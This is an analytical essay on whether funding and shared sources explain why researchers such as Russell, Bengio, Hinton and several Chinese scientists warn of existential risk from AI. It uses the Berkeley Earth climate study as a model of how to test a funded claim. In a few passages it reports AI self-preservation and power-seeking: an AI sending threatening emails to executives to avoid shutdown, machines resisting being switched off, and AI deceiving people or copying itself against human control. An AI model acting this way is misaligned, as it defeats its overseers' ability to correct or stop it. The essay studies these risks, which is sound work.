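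Muller listed his donors in the same statement. The project had raised $623,087, including $150,000 from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation. Koch and his brother David were oil billionaires and the country's most prominent funders of opposition to limits on fossil fuels. The foundation's gift was the largest private one but only 24% of the total. A federal laboratory gave more, and a fund that Bill Gates had created gave $100,000.

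People on both sides judged the project by its funding before it had any results. A writer at Grist mocked it for accepting cash from "one of the biggest funders of anti-science disinformation in the world". In the Los Angeles Times' *Berkeley scientists’ climate data review puts them at center of national debate*, the atmospheric scientist Benjamin Santer asked why any scientist would take the money, and Kevin Trenberth, another leading climate scientist, said he suspected an agenda. But Watts liked what he called the "lack of strings attached to funding", according to Skeptical Science's *The BEST Kind of Skepticism*, and promised to accept whatever the team found, even if it proved him wrong.

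### What Berkeley Earth found

The team, which called itself Berkeley Earth, used almost every station it could find, including those with short or broken records. When a record jumped suddenly, the program cut it in two and treated the pieces as separate stations, so nobody had to decide by hand how to mend it. Physics Today's *Earth’s land surface temperature trends* (2013) describes the rest of the method. Each monthly reading is the sum of four parts:

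measured temperature = global average + effect of latitude and height + station's own error + local weather

Local weather should cancel out over enough time and space. The program therefore estimated the global averages and station errors that left the least "weather" unexplained, repeating the calculation until the results stopped changing.

In March 2011 Muller told the congressional committee that a first analysis, of a random 2% of the stations, showed land warming of about 0.7°C since 1957, very close to what the other groups had reported. Badly placed American stations showed no faster warming than well-placed ones. In October the team posted four papers with the full analysis, which reached the same answer using rural stations alone. The published version, *A New Estimate of the Average Earth Surface Land Temperature* (Rohde, Muller and colleagues, 2012), puts the rise between the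 1950s and the 2000s at 0.90 ± 0.05°C.

Muller (2012) then made a much bolder claim about the warming in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, an article for The New York Times: "Humans are almost entirely the cause." His team had tried to match the temperature curve to solar activity, world population and simple mathematical functions, and carbon dioxide fitted best by far. Muller admitted that a good fit doesn't prove causation. Scientific American's *Converted Contrarian Argues Humans "Almost Entirely" to Blame for Climate Change* reported that Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had co-written the four earlier papers, declined to work on the new one and called its analysis "way oversimplistic". In *Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature*, the sceptic David Whitehouse praised the openness of the work but thought its conclusions went too far for the data. Both critics had a point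 about the method. Other climate scientists had much better grounds for blaming carbon dioxide, and Muller's curve-fitting added little to them. His work is therefore strong independent confirmation of the amount of warming, but only weak confirmation of its cause.

The story of Muller's conversion is also somewhat exaggerated. He told the newspaper's readers that he had once doubted "the very existence of global warming". But when Donald (2012), in *The BEST is yet to come*, asked whether he had really been a sceptic, he replied, "If anything, I was agnostic." In an earlier book, he had accepted that humans contribute to the greenhouse effect. An agnostic's change of mind is less surprising than an opponent's, so it is weaker evidence.

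Watts did not keep his promise. He complained that the team had published before peer review, and in 2012 he released his own analysis, also before peer review, in which he argued that badly placed stations exaggerated the American trend. The Charles Koch Foundation does not seem to have minded the result. Its *Foundation Statement on Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature Project* (2017) says that grant recipients "hold full control over their findings".

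### Was it news?

Most climate scientists were indifferent to the 2011 findings. In Scientific American's *Skeptical Research Effort Confirms Global Warming, Again*, a reporter asked NASA's Gavin Schmidt whether they were newsworthy, and he said, "No." Peter Thorne, an expert on temperature records, had predicted in March that the extra stations would make "next to no difference". On RealClimate, eric thought the only newsworthy thing about the results was that an outsider with Koch money had produced them.

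That is a better reason than he made it sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the established groups have inflated the warming. A careful new team would match the groups' figures perhaps 90% of the time if those figures are sound, and perhaps 10% of the time if they are inflated. A match should then raise the reader's trust in the groups from 50% to 90%. Schmidt, who might have started at 99%, would move only to 99.9%. So a study that barely changes a specialist's view can matter a lot to someone who distrusts specialists, and those are the people who make follow-the-money arguments.

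Thorne called Berkeley Earth's work useful but not especially novel, and wished that another ten groups would look at the problem independently. Those groups would have shared Berkeley Earth's reliance on existing collections of thermometer readings. A new analysis can expose bias in how scientists chose and adjusted the readings, but not a fault that all the thermometers shared. Thorne pointed to melting glaciers, rising seas and warmer deep oceans as a check on that kind of fault.

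The Koch money was a poor guide to the temperature record because anyone could check the record using the data and code that Berkeley Earth put online. The organisation later promoted natural gas as a "bridging fuel" on the way to lower emissions, and Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support* lists the foundation of an American natural gas association among its donors. No evidence shows that the gas money shaped the advice. But whether gas is a good bridging fuel depends on forecasts and value judgements, and readers who can't check those have more reason to ask who funded the advice.

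### Could anyone test AI risk this way?

The funding effects found in medicine and tobacco research don't carry over directly to AI. They come from companies with a product to protect, whereas Coefficient Giving sells nothing. It does have a settled view that AI could be catastrophic, and nobody knows whether that kind of view biases research more or less than a product does. The evidence from medicine is more useful as a guide to where to look for bias, because sponsors had most of their measurable influence through the choice of what to study, what to compare it with and what to publish. A critic of EA funding should therefore spend less time looking for insincere scientists and more time examining which questions got grants and which answers got publicity.

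Berkeley Earth was convincing on temperature because some of its funders would have preferred a different answer, it redid the analysis from the raw readings, and its result was a number that rival teams could compare with their own. Of these three conditions, an opposed funder would be the easiest to arrange for AI. Somebody who thinks the danger is exaggerated could pay a capable group to examine it, with a prior agreement to publish whatever the group found. AI companies are a less obvious choice for this role than oil billionaires were, since people disagree about whether talk of danger hurts the companies' business or advertises it.

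Critics can test part of the case for existential risk themselves, because some of its steps are claims about how AI systems behave, such as whether a model will deceive its users to reach a goal. Even a hostile laboratory can repeat the experiments behind those claims if it has access to the same model. Bostrom's argument has no experiment to repeat, so critics can only reassess its premises, and two careful readers may disagree about those without either making an identifiable mistake.

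Estimates of extinction risk from AI are hard to test against outcomes. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. If people are still here in 2050, both researchers will have expected that, and the odds should shift towards the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.11 (0.999 divided by 0.9).

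Climate forecasts have a milder form of the same difficulty. Berkeley Earth measured past warming, and eric was right that no past trend, however accurately measured, could show by itself that warming would continue. People trust the forecast because physicists worked out what should happen and then it did. Researchers who worry about AI could try something similar by writing down, before the next systems exist, how they expect those systems to behave if the worry is sound and if it isn't. Registering these predictions would also make it harder to leave the failed ones unpublished. A good record would support the early steps of a threat model, but not the last step, from misbehaving AI systems to the end of humanity.

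## How senior researchers came to worry

By 1965 Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had written about machines that people might fail to control. This was decades before Moskovitz, Tallinn or Musk had money to donate, so effective altruist funding can't have created the idea. It is harder to tell whether today's senior researchers became worried independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because both groups drew on some of the same early papers.

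### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing argued that people could teach a machine much as they teach a child. A schoolmaster would press one key to give it pleasure and another to give it pain, and a fairly simple machine would gradually become much more capable. If this worked, Turing argued, the machines would soon overtake people, they would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

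*The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), observes that Turing did not say whether this would be good or bad. He was less neutral in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951. In a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing called it a "new danger" and thought people would feel humbled even if they could control the machines by turning off the power. He didn't think the danger was close. *Mocking AI Panic* reports that he expected it, if it came at all, within the next thousand years.

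*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warned that machines work so fast that their operators may not realise something is wrong until it is too late to step in. This danger doesn't depend on machines being cleverer than people. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because the bottles don't sell. Similarly, a machine trained on war games might win by the games' scoring rules even if the country is lost. He therefore argued that people should make sure the goal they give a machine is what they really want and not just something that resembles it.

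Wiener also had some evidence, since programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

Both men mention Samuel Butler, whose satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes a warning that machines will take over, so their agreement isn't completely independent. But Wiener gave his own reasons, pointing out that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power and basing his warning on machines that learn.

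Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, made the argument that later writers quote most. His paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" came out in 1965 (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*), and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces a first version to 1959. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

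Good's argument depends on how hard each improvement is to find. If every generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth will be more than 100 times as capable as the original. But if each gain is only half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines will never be more than about 21% better than the original. Good gave no reason to expect the first pattern rather than the second.

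Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, so he wasn't issuing a warning. The New Statesman (2023) reports that by 1998 he suspected he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", because competition between countries would make a machine takeover impossible to stop. His change of mind is better evidence than the famous 1965 passage because he was reversing a published opinion and had no donor to please.

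### How Good's idea spread

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Yudkowsky opened a long paper on the intelligence explosion with Good's definition, then examined how quickly improvements would build on each other, a question Good had left open. An intelligence explosion is also central to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both belonged to an online group of transhumanists, people who hope that technology will transform the human body and mind, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

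Good's idea also reached academics through other people. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, knew Good and remembered him as a funny man who called many of his own ideas "partly baked". After becoming president of the main professional association for AI researchers, Horvitz organised a meeting at Asilomar in California on the long-term effects of AI. He did this partly because people outside the field were treating Good's paper as a kind of Bible.

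Most of the researchers at Asilomar were sceptical, according to Khatchadourian. They asked whether intelligence could rise like a share price, and whether software could rewrite itself without breaking down. David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, still thought the idea worth taking seriously, because he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. The panel asked for more technical work, but also worried that the transhumanists had created a false sense of urgency. Even this early academic discussion was therefore partly a response to the people who later influenced effective altruism.

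Wiener's paper may have had less influence on that community. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper “Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation”*, a contributor to LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, was struck by how closely Wiener had anticipated the forum's themes. If its members did not learn those themes from Wiener, the overlap is a small piece of independent support.

A researcher who got the idea of an intelligence explosion from I. J. Good doesn't depend on EA money or on Bostrom, but Bostrom drew on Good too.

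### Stuart Russell

Russell's public record on the subject goes back furthest of the three. In 1995 he and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by asking "What if we do succeed?" By the third edition, in 2010, they discussed Good's intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky on how to design "friendly" AI. So Russell almost certainly knew Yudkowsky's version of the argument before he began to campaign.

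In April 2014 Russell published an article in The Huffington Post with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that the creation of AI would be the biggest event in history and might also be the last, and they credited Good with the idea of machines that repeatedly improve themselves. Bostrom's book came out a few months later, and Open Philanthropy's AI programme began two years later.

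Russell's co-authors were less remote from the movement's donors. Tegmark had just founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others. (Good's argument stayed with him: in the story that opens Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), the fictional engineers train their AI to program other AIs because Good has convinced them.)

In 2015 Khatchadourian described Russell as one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI. Russell had been reading about the history of physics before the atomic bomb. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered how much energy atoms contain, called the idea of using it "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told this story to AI researchers as a warning that the breakthroughs they still needed might come overnight. The story is a good reply to anyone certain that advanced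 AI is far away, but it gives no reason to think that advanced AI is near.

Russell also pointed to new evidence from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data and had progressed rapidly since about 2010. He said nearly all his contemporaries had seen advances they hadn't expected, and gave the example of a four-legged robot that regained its balance after someone kicked it.

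Russell set out his full case in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, but nobody can write down everything people care about. A very capable machine would pursue the flawed objective anyway, and would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't achieve anything then. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

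The book clearly shows the influence of his reading. He quotes Wiener's warning about the purpose people put into a machine and, like Bostrom, compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. So Russell is a much better example of Goldman's expert, who learns an argument from someone else and then adds to it, than of someone who reached the conclusion alone. He spotted a specific fault in how his own field sets objectives, and people who know nothing of Bostrom can check whether he is right.

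### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio knew the argument for existential risk from AI for years before it affected him. In an interview from autumn 2023, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he said he had first met it about a decade earlier, when one of his master's students, David Krueger, was already very concerned about it. Bengio paid little attention because he thought dangerous AI was so far off that nobody could do much about it yet.

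He gave a fuller account in a 2023 essay on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read *Human Compatible* before it was published and understood Russell's reasons for thinking that people might lose control of superhuman AI. But he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, with plenty of benefits along the way, and he kept working on giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, which he considered the main thing they lacked.

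When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, though, he was impressed. The system had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected, and could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 was clearly better at reasoning, and he thought OpenAI had probably achieved that just by using more computing power and data. His own research seemed likely to close some of the remaining gap. He came to think, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

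That spring he signed the letter calling for a pause. His reasons included the risks of misuse and loss of control. A user could turn a harmless model into a malicious one with a little extra training, and a program called AutoGPT had turned a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet.

Bengio also began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He thanks Krueger, among others, at the end of the essay. So he drew on the safety literature, including work by people close to effective altruism, but he turned to it after the new systems had alarmed him.

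He told Obsolete that the two parts of his concern added up like "one plus one". He had learned from Russell that people didn't know how to make advanced AI safe, and from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that such AI might arrive soon.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Unusually, a reporter recorded Hinton's views eight years before he became famous for them. In 2015 Khatchadourian followed Bostrom to a conference at the Royal Society in London, where Hinton was the keynote speaker. Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and was in "the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton said that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. He admitted that he carried on with the research anyway because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

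When Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton replied that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. The exception, he said, was a baby, whose mother has a biological attachment to it. He used almost the same example in May 2023, when he left Google and told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that there was a significant chance of AI wiping out humanity. Meeting Bostrom hadn't made him campaign. In 2015 he already had his main reason for doubting that people could stay in control, but he didn't see the problem as urgent.

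Two things changed that. In his last few years at Google, Hinton tried to design AI that would run on analog chips, which use far less power than digital ones. He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that such chips could cut the power needed from a megawatt to 30 watts, about what a brain uses. But each chip would have to learn for itself, and he came to think, with some regret, that digital AI had an advantage he had underrated.

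The other was that PaLM, a language model Google announced in April 2022, could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus. He said that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than anything he was building, and that he now wondered whether digital intelligence was simply a superior form. Because he worked at Google, he did not have to wait for ChatGPT to see what such models could do.

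Hinton told Lazarus that when people face two alternatives and understand very little, they should say 50%. Taken literally, that rule would give the same answer for any poorly understood disaster, so the figure mostly reflects his uncertainty and deserves less weight than his reasons.

### How digital copies pool what they learn

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect each other. In a digital system, engineers can copy those numbers exactly and run the same network on thousands of computers. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the summary of a talk at MIT, describes what this makes possible. Each copy studies different data and works out how its weights should change. The copies then average their changes:

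new weight = old weight + average of the changes from all copies

Suppose one of the weights is 0.50. A copy training on medical papers calculates that the weight should rise by 0.04, and one training on court judgments calculates that it should fall by 0.02. The average change is a rise of 0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. They average the changes to every other weight in the same way. If the copies process equal amounts of text and share their changes after each step, they learn what a single machine would have learned from taking that step on all the data. With thousands of copies, each one learns from far more text than it could process alone.

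People can't pass on knowledge by copying connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired the same way. A teacher has to talk, and the pupil has to work out what to change. Bengio gives the speed of speech as 39 bits (units of information) per second, and Hinton puts the number of connections in a brain at about 100 trillion. Even at one bit per connection, reciting a brain's contents would take about 80,000 years. A data link carrying 100 billion bits per second could send an AI model's trillion weights, at 16 bits each, in under three minutes.

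Analog AI systems, like people, could not copy their knowledge directly to one another. The knowledge would depend on the quirks of one chip and be lost when that chip failed, which is why Hinton calls the approach "mortal". A new chip could learn only by imitating the old one's answers. Engineers can speed this up by also training the new chip on how likely the old one considered each possible answer. Hinton compares this to an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian, but an odd one that looks quite like a Raphael. Learning this way is still much slower than copying the weights.

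The argument explains well how a chatbot can know thousands of times more than any one person. It's less convincing as a case that digital AI will be cleverer, because someone who has read every medical paper isn't necessarily the best doctor. The chatbots Hinton was describing also pooled their knowledge during training, not while they talked to users. Pooling knowledge doesn't give a machine a reason to take over either. For that, Hinton relies on the separate claim that a system able to set its own subgoals will find that more control helps with nearly every goal. Bostrom had made much the same point in *Superintelligence*, and Hinton may have got it from him or from someone who had read him.

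The argument about copying is more clearly Hinton's own. Turing had mentioned that machines wouldn't die and could learn from each other, but he imagined them talking, which is slower than copying. Hinton reached his conclusion through engineering, while trying to make the rival technology work. By Barnett's reasoning, his testimony is stronger because he was hoping for the opposite result.

### Did new AI systems cause the change?

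| Researcher | Early contact with the argument | New evidence he cited | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | His own textbook, 1995 | Progress in deep learning | 2014 |
| Bengio | His student Krueger, about 2013 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| Hinton | Conversation with Bostrom, 2015 | Work on analog chips, PaLM | May 2023 |

Bengio and Hinton had each known about the risk for years without acting on it, then both spoke out within two months of each other. A new AI system explains the timing better than the argument for the risk, which should have persuaded them earlier if it were enough on its own. Both men cite specific abilities that surprised them, and they were well qualified to judge those abilities.

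A new system could make such a difference without anyone revising the argument. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Bengio had always thought there was a 20% chance that people would lose control of human-level AI once it existed. If he gave it a 5% chance of existing within 20 years, the chance of losing control by then was at most 1%. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to raise that 5% to 90%, the chance of losing control rose to as much as 18%.

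But the new systems were mainly evidence about timing. A model that can explain a joke is much more likely to exist if human-level AI is near than if it is a century away. It is about equally likely to exist whether or not people will be able to control human-level AI, so it is almost no evidence about control. AutoGPT and cheap retraining gave Bengio slightly more evidence about the danger, but he relied on Russell and the safety literature for most of that part of his argument.

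Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had seen the same systems but told Rothman that he wasn't scared of AI. He thought it would be relatively easy to give machines goals that match ours. He and Hinton disagreed about how hard AI would be to control, and no chatbot released by 2023 could have settled the question.

Russell fits this explanation less well, because he spoke out eight years before ChatGPT. Deep learning had already surprised him and his colleagues, and opinion in the field shifted at about the same time. Researchers at the earlier Asilomar meeting had been mostly sceptical, but those who met in Puerto Rico in January 2015 agreed on an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Deep learning took off between the two meetings, but Bostrom's book also came out and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the second meeting, was founded.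 Nobody can say how much each contributed to the shift.

New arguments also played some part in 2023. Bengio cites a talk that Hinton gave at Cambridge that May on the advantages of digital hardware. Bengio had signed the pause letter two months earlier, so the talk can't have started his concern, but it gave him another reason for it. Because Bengio draws on Hinton's argument, the two aren't fully independent sources for the claim that AI will surpass people.

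These accounts rely heavily on memory, and people tend to tidy up the story of how they changed their minds. Hinton told Lazarus that he had always more or less ignored the threat of AI wiping out humanity, which makes his change of mind sound more sudden than his 2015 remarks suggest. He told Lazarus about PaLM and a joke, and six months later he told Rothman about ChatGPT and a different joke. Both stories may well be true, but it's hard to know which system influenced him more. Bengio wrote in his essay that Russell's book had not changed his basic view that AI research was on a good path, but he told Obsolete that he began to see how hard the problem was when he read it. Those statements are compatible, but they give different impressions of how much he owed to Russell.

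News reports can add further distortions. The BBC reported in a May 2023 headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies having said so. He also warns that his own thinking probably still contains biases. Khatchadourian's 2015 account of Hinton is more reliable than any of these later stories, because neither man could have known then that Hinton would later have to explain a change of mind.

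## Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophe

Hinton, Bengio and Russell publish in the same journals and read each other's work, so people who argue that AI poses an existential risk often point to scientists in China, who have a different government and different funders. Some senior Chinese scientists warn of catastrophe, and a few were discussing it before ChatGPT came out. But most of their best-known warnings date from 2023 or later, and many come from meetings that a Western non-profit organises.

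### Before ChatGPT

In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, summarises his argument that engineers could copy what the brain does, in hardware or in simulation, and that electronic parts would eventually outperform biological ones. The machines could also run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. Huang hoped that people would merge with the superbrain, though he admitted they might meet devils instead of angels. He ended by translating a line of Turing's into Classical Chinese: 吾等目力短亦浅,能见百事待践行 (we can see only a short distance ahead, but plenty there that needs to be done).

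Huang was more hopeful than worried, as Good was in 1965. The line from Turing suggests that Huang had read the same early authors as everyone else.

By 2021 he had moved closer to a warning. He and six colleagues wrote that year about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. They attributed the risks to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram points out that this roughly matches an earlier Western list of safety problems, but also finds the paper confused. The group suggests using evolutionary algorithms to give AI human values, then says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult and that only copying a whole brain in software would work. The argument is weak, but Bostrom's readers don't usually make this mistake, which suggests that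 the group was thinking independently.

Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots were about as clever as humans, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are unpredictable, and his main examples were biased algorithms and deepfakes. He dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he had a commercial interest in the subject.

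*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, dates concern about catastrophe among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. This concern reached official policy in 2021, when a government advisory committee led by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, published ethical norms for AI that included keeping it always under human control. The regulations that followed dealt with more immediate matters, such as recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

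The best evidence from this period is a survey that Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran from May to July 2021. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports that 68% of respondents thought "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level in every respect, would pose a risk to human existence. Asked to describe the risks in their own words, respondents mentioned loss of control most often. Still, 77% wanted people to develop strong AI. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views.

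Only 29% of the 1,032 respondents worked in AI, and they were less likely than the others to see a risk to human existence. But among senior respondents with honours from China's main AI and computing bodies, 72% saw such a risk, which works out at 44 of the 61 who seem to have answered.

Zeng's team recruited people partly through friends on the messaging service WeChat, so the sample may not be representative. The question also didn't measure how large people thought the risk was, so a respondent who put it at 1% and one who put it at 90% could both say yes. But all the answers came in before ChatGPT, the pause letter and the first international dialogue, so none of these can have influenced them, though Western surveys, books and science fiction could have.

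### Speaking to Chinese audiences

Chinese statements about AI safety are easy to misread because the word 安全 (ānquán) means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI 安全 may want to stop AI from escaping human control or to stop chatbots from criticising the Communist Party.

Scientists also have to avoid contradicting the party, but Logogram argues that they have a good deal of freedom on subjects where the leadership hasn't made up its mind. Their warnings are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, since many appeared only in Chinese, in speeches that nobody promoted abroad. Logogram finds it more plausible that some speak up because they want to belong to a global class of far-sighted technologists.

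Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, gave the starkest warning. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. If people did nothing, he said, "we are going to be eliminated" (quoted by Singer and colleagues). The conference was almost exclusively domestic until 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, so Yao was probably not speaking mainly to a foreign audience.

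Yao warned of existential risks (生存性风险) again in June 2025. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Daniel Fu, 2025) reports that Yao's example was an AI model that sent threatening emails to company executives to stop them from shutting it down. This sounds like one of the staged tests that Anthropic, an American AI company, published that year. Western researchers had access to the same tests, so Yao's warning is not fully independent of theirs.

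Huang now sounds more worried than he did in 2015. He predicted in 2024 that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, only far faster, and asked what would be left for us to do (还要我们干什么?). He signed the pause letter in 2023, but in 2025 he told an interviewer that it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. But the state-backed laboratory he chairs, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has not produced much safety research, as Logogram notes.

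Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later but has put more resources behind it. He says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, though his public comments on safety are more recent. He argues that AI safety should improve as fast as ability, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would be a line at 45 degrees. Logogram suspects that the graph was influenced by METR, an American evaluation group, which had published a similar one shortly before. Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

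Xue Lan talks more about institutions than about extinction. In July 2024 he led the drafting of a paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it. Two months later, Chinese and Western scientists used the same phrase in a joint statement. So ideas may have travelled from China to the West as well.

### The dialogues and who pays for them

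Many of the joint warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, convened the first in October 2023, just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, covers the meetings up to 2025, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

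| Meeting | Main subject of the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Global coordination on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, such as AI that copies itself or seeks power without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people and undermine human control |
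| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The signatories in Beijing wrote of existential risks, but the London declaration that followed mostly concerns criminals and terrorists who use AI. It warns that within a year people with little technical skill will gain some of the hacking abilities of states. It treats loss of control as a later challenge, so it is weaker support for the idea that AI itself will turn on people, even though Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang all signed it.

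Zhang has signed at least four of the five statements. Such signatures are weak evidence of a scientist's own reasoning, because a group that wants everyone to sign must choose words everyone can accept. Participants wrote the London declaration together over three days. Organisers also choose whom to invite, and they probably invite few people who would refuse to sign.

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the dialogues. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an American AI safety research organisation, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Until then FAR.AI was its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles the money of a project with no legal status of its own.

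Effective altruist funders have supported FAR.AI, which the Safe AI Forum was part of until 2025, but it's hard to say how much of their money went into the dialogues. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025. But FAR.AI raised that money for its own research and other programmes, in the year that the Safe AI Forum left, so the announcement doesn't establish who paid for the first three meetings. The Packard Foundation, whose wealth comes from the computer company Hewlett-Packard, gave $450,000 specifically for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026, according to Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The Safe AI Forum accepts no money from corporate AI labs, which protects it from a different conflict of interest.

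The personal links to effective altruism are clearer than the financial ones. Toby Ord signed the Beijing statement, and FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, signed the first three statements, as did Heide and McGurk. But the dialogues also have Chinese backers. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, were partners in the 2025 meeting. Managers from Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research, signed the Beijing statement. They had a commercial reason to keep quiet about red lines, although the statement was not binding.

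Concordia AI connects the two sides year-round. It is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, and its founder, Brian Tse, advises the World AI Conference and sits on the safety committee of China's AI industry alliance. He is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. GovAI grew out of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, where Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng was once a research fellow, according to the Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*. It is unclear who funds Concordia, but whether or not effective altruist donors do, some of its staff learned about AI risk in the movement's institutions.

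*Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), another international report, lists a 14-member steering committee that includes Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zhou and Tse, as well as Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. Many of the same people were involved in the London declaration, so counting the two as separate groups of experts would count those people twice.

### China's answer to the safety institutes

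At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI. Some of China's leading AI thinkers then wanted China to have one too. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, found no sign that China would create one until a conference in Beijing the following June. Max Tegmark spoke on a panel there, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about the idea of a Chinese institute. In July the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which dangers they meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward as candidates.

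The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at a summit in Paris in February 2025. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, reports that Xue presented it there as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes and that Yao gave a keynote speech. But CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, budget or Chinese-language website. They think its leaders are sincerely worried about catastrophe and that the government backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

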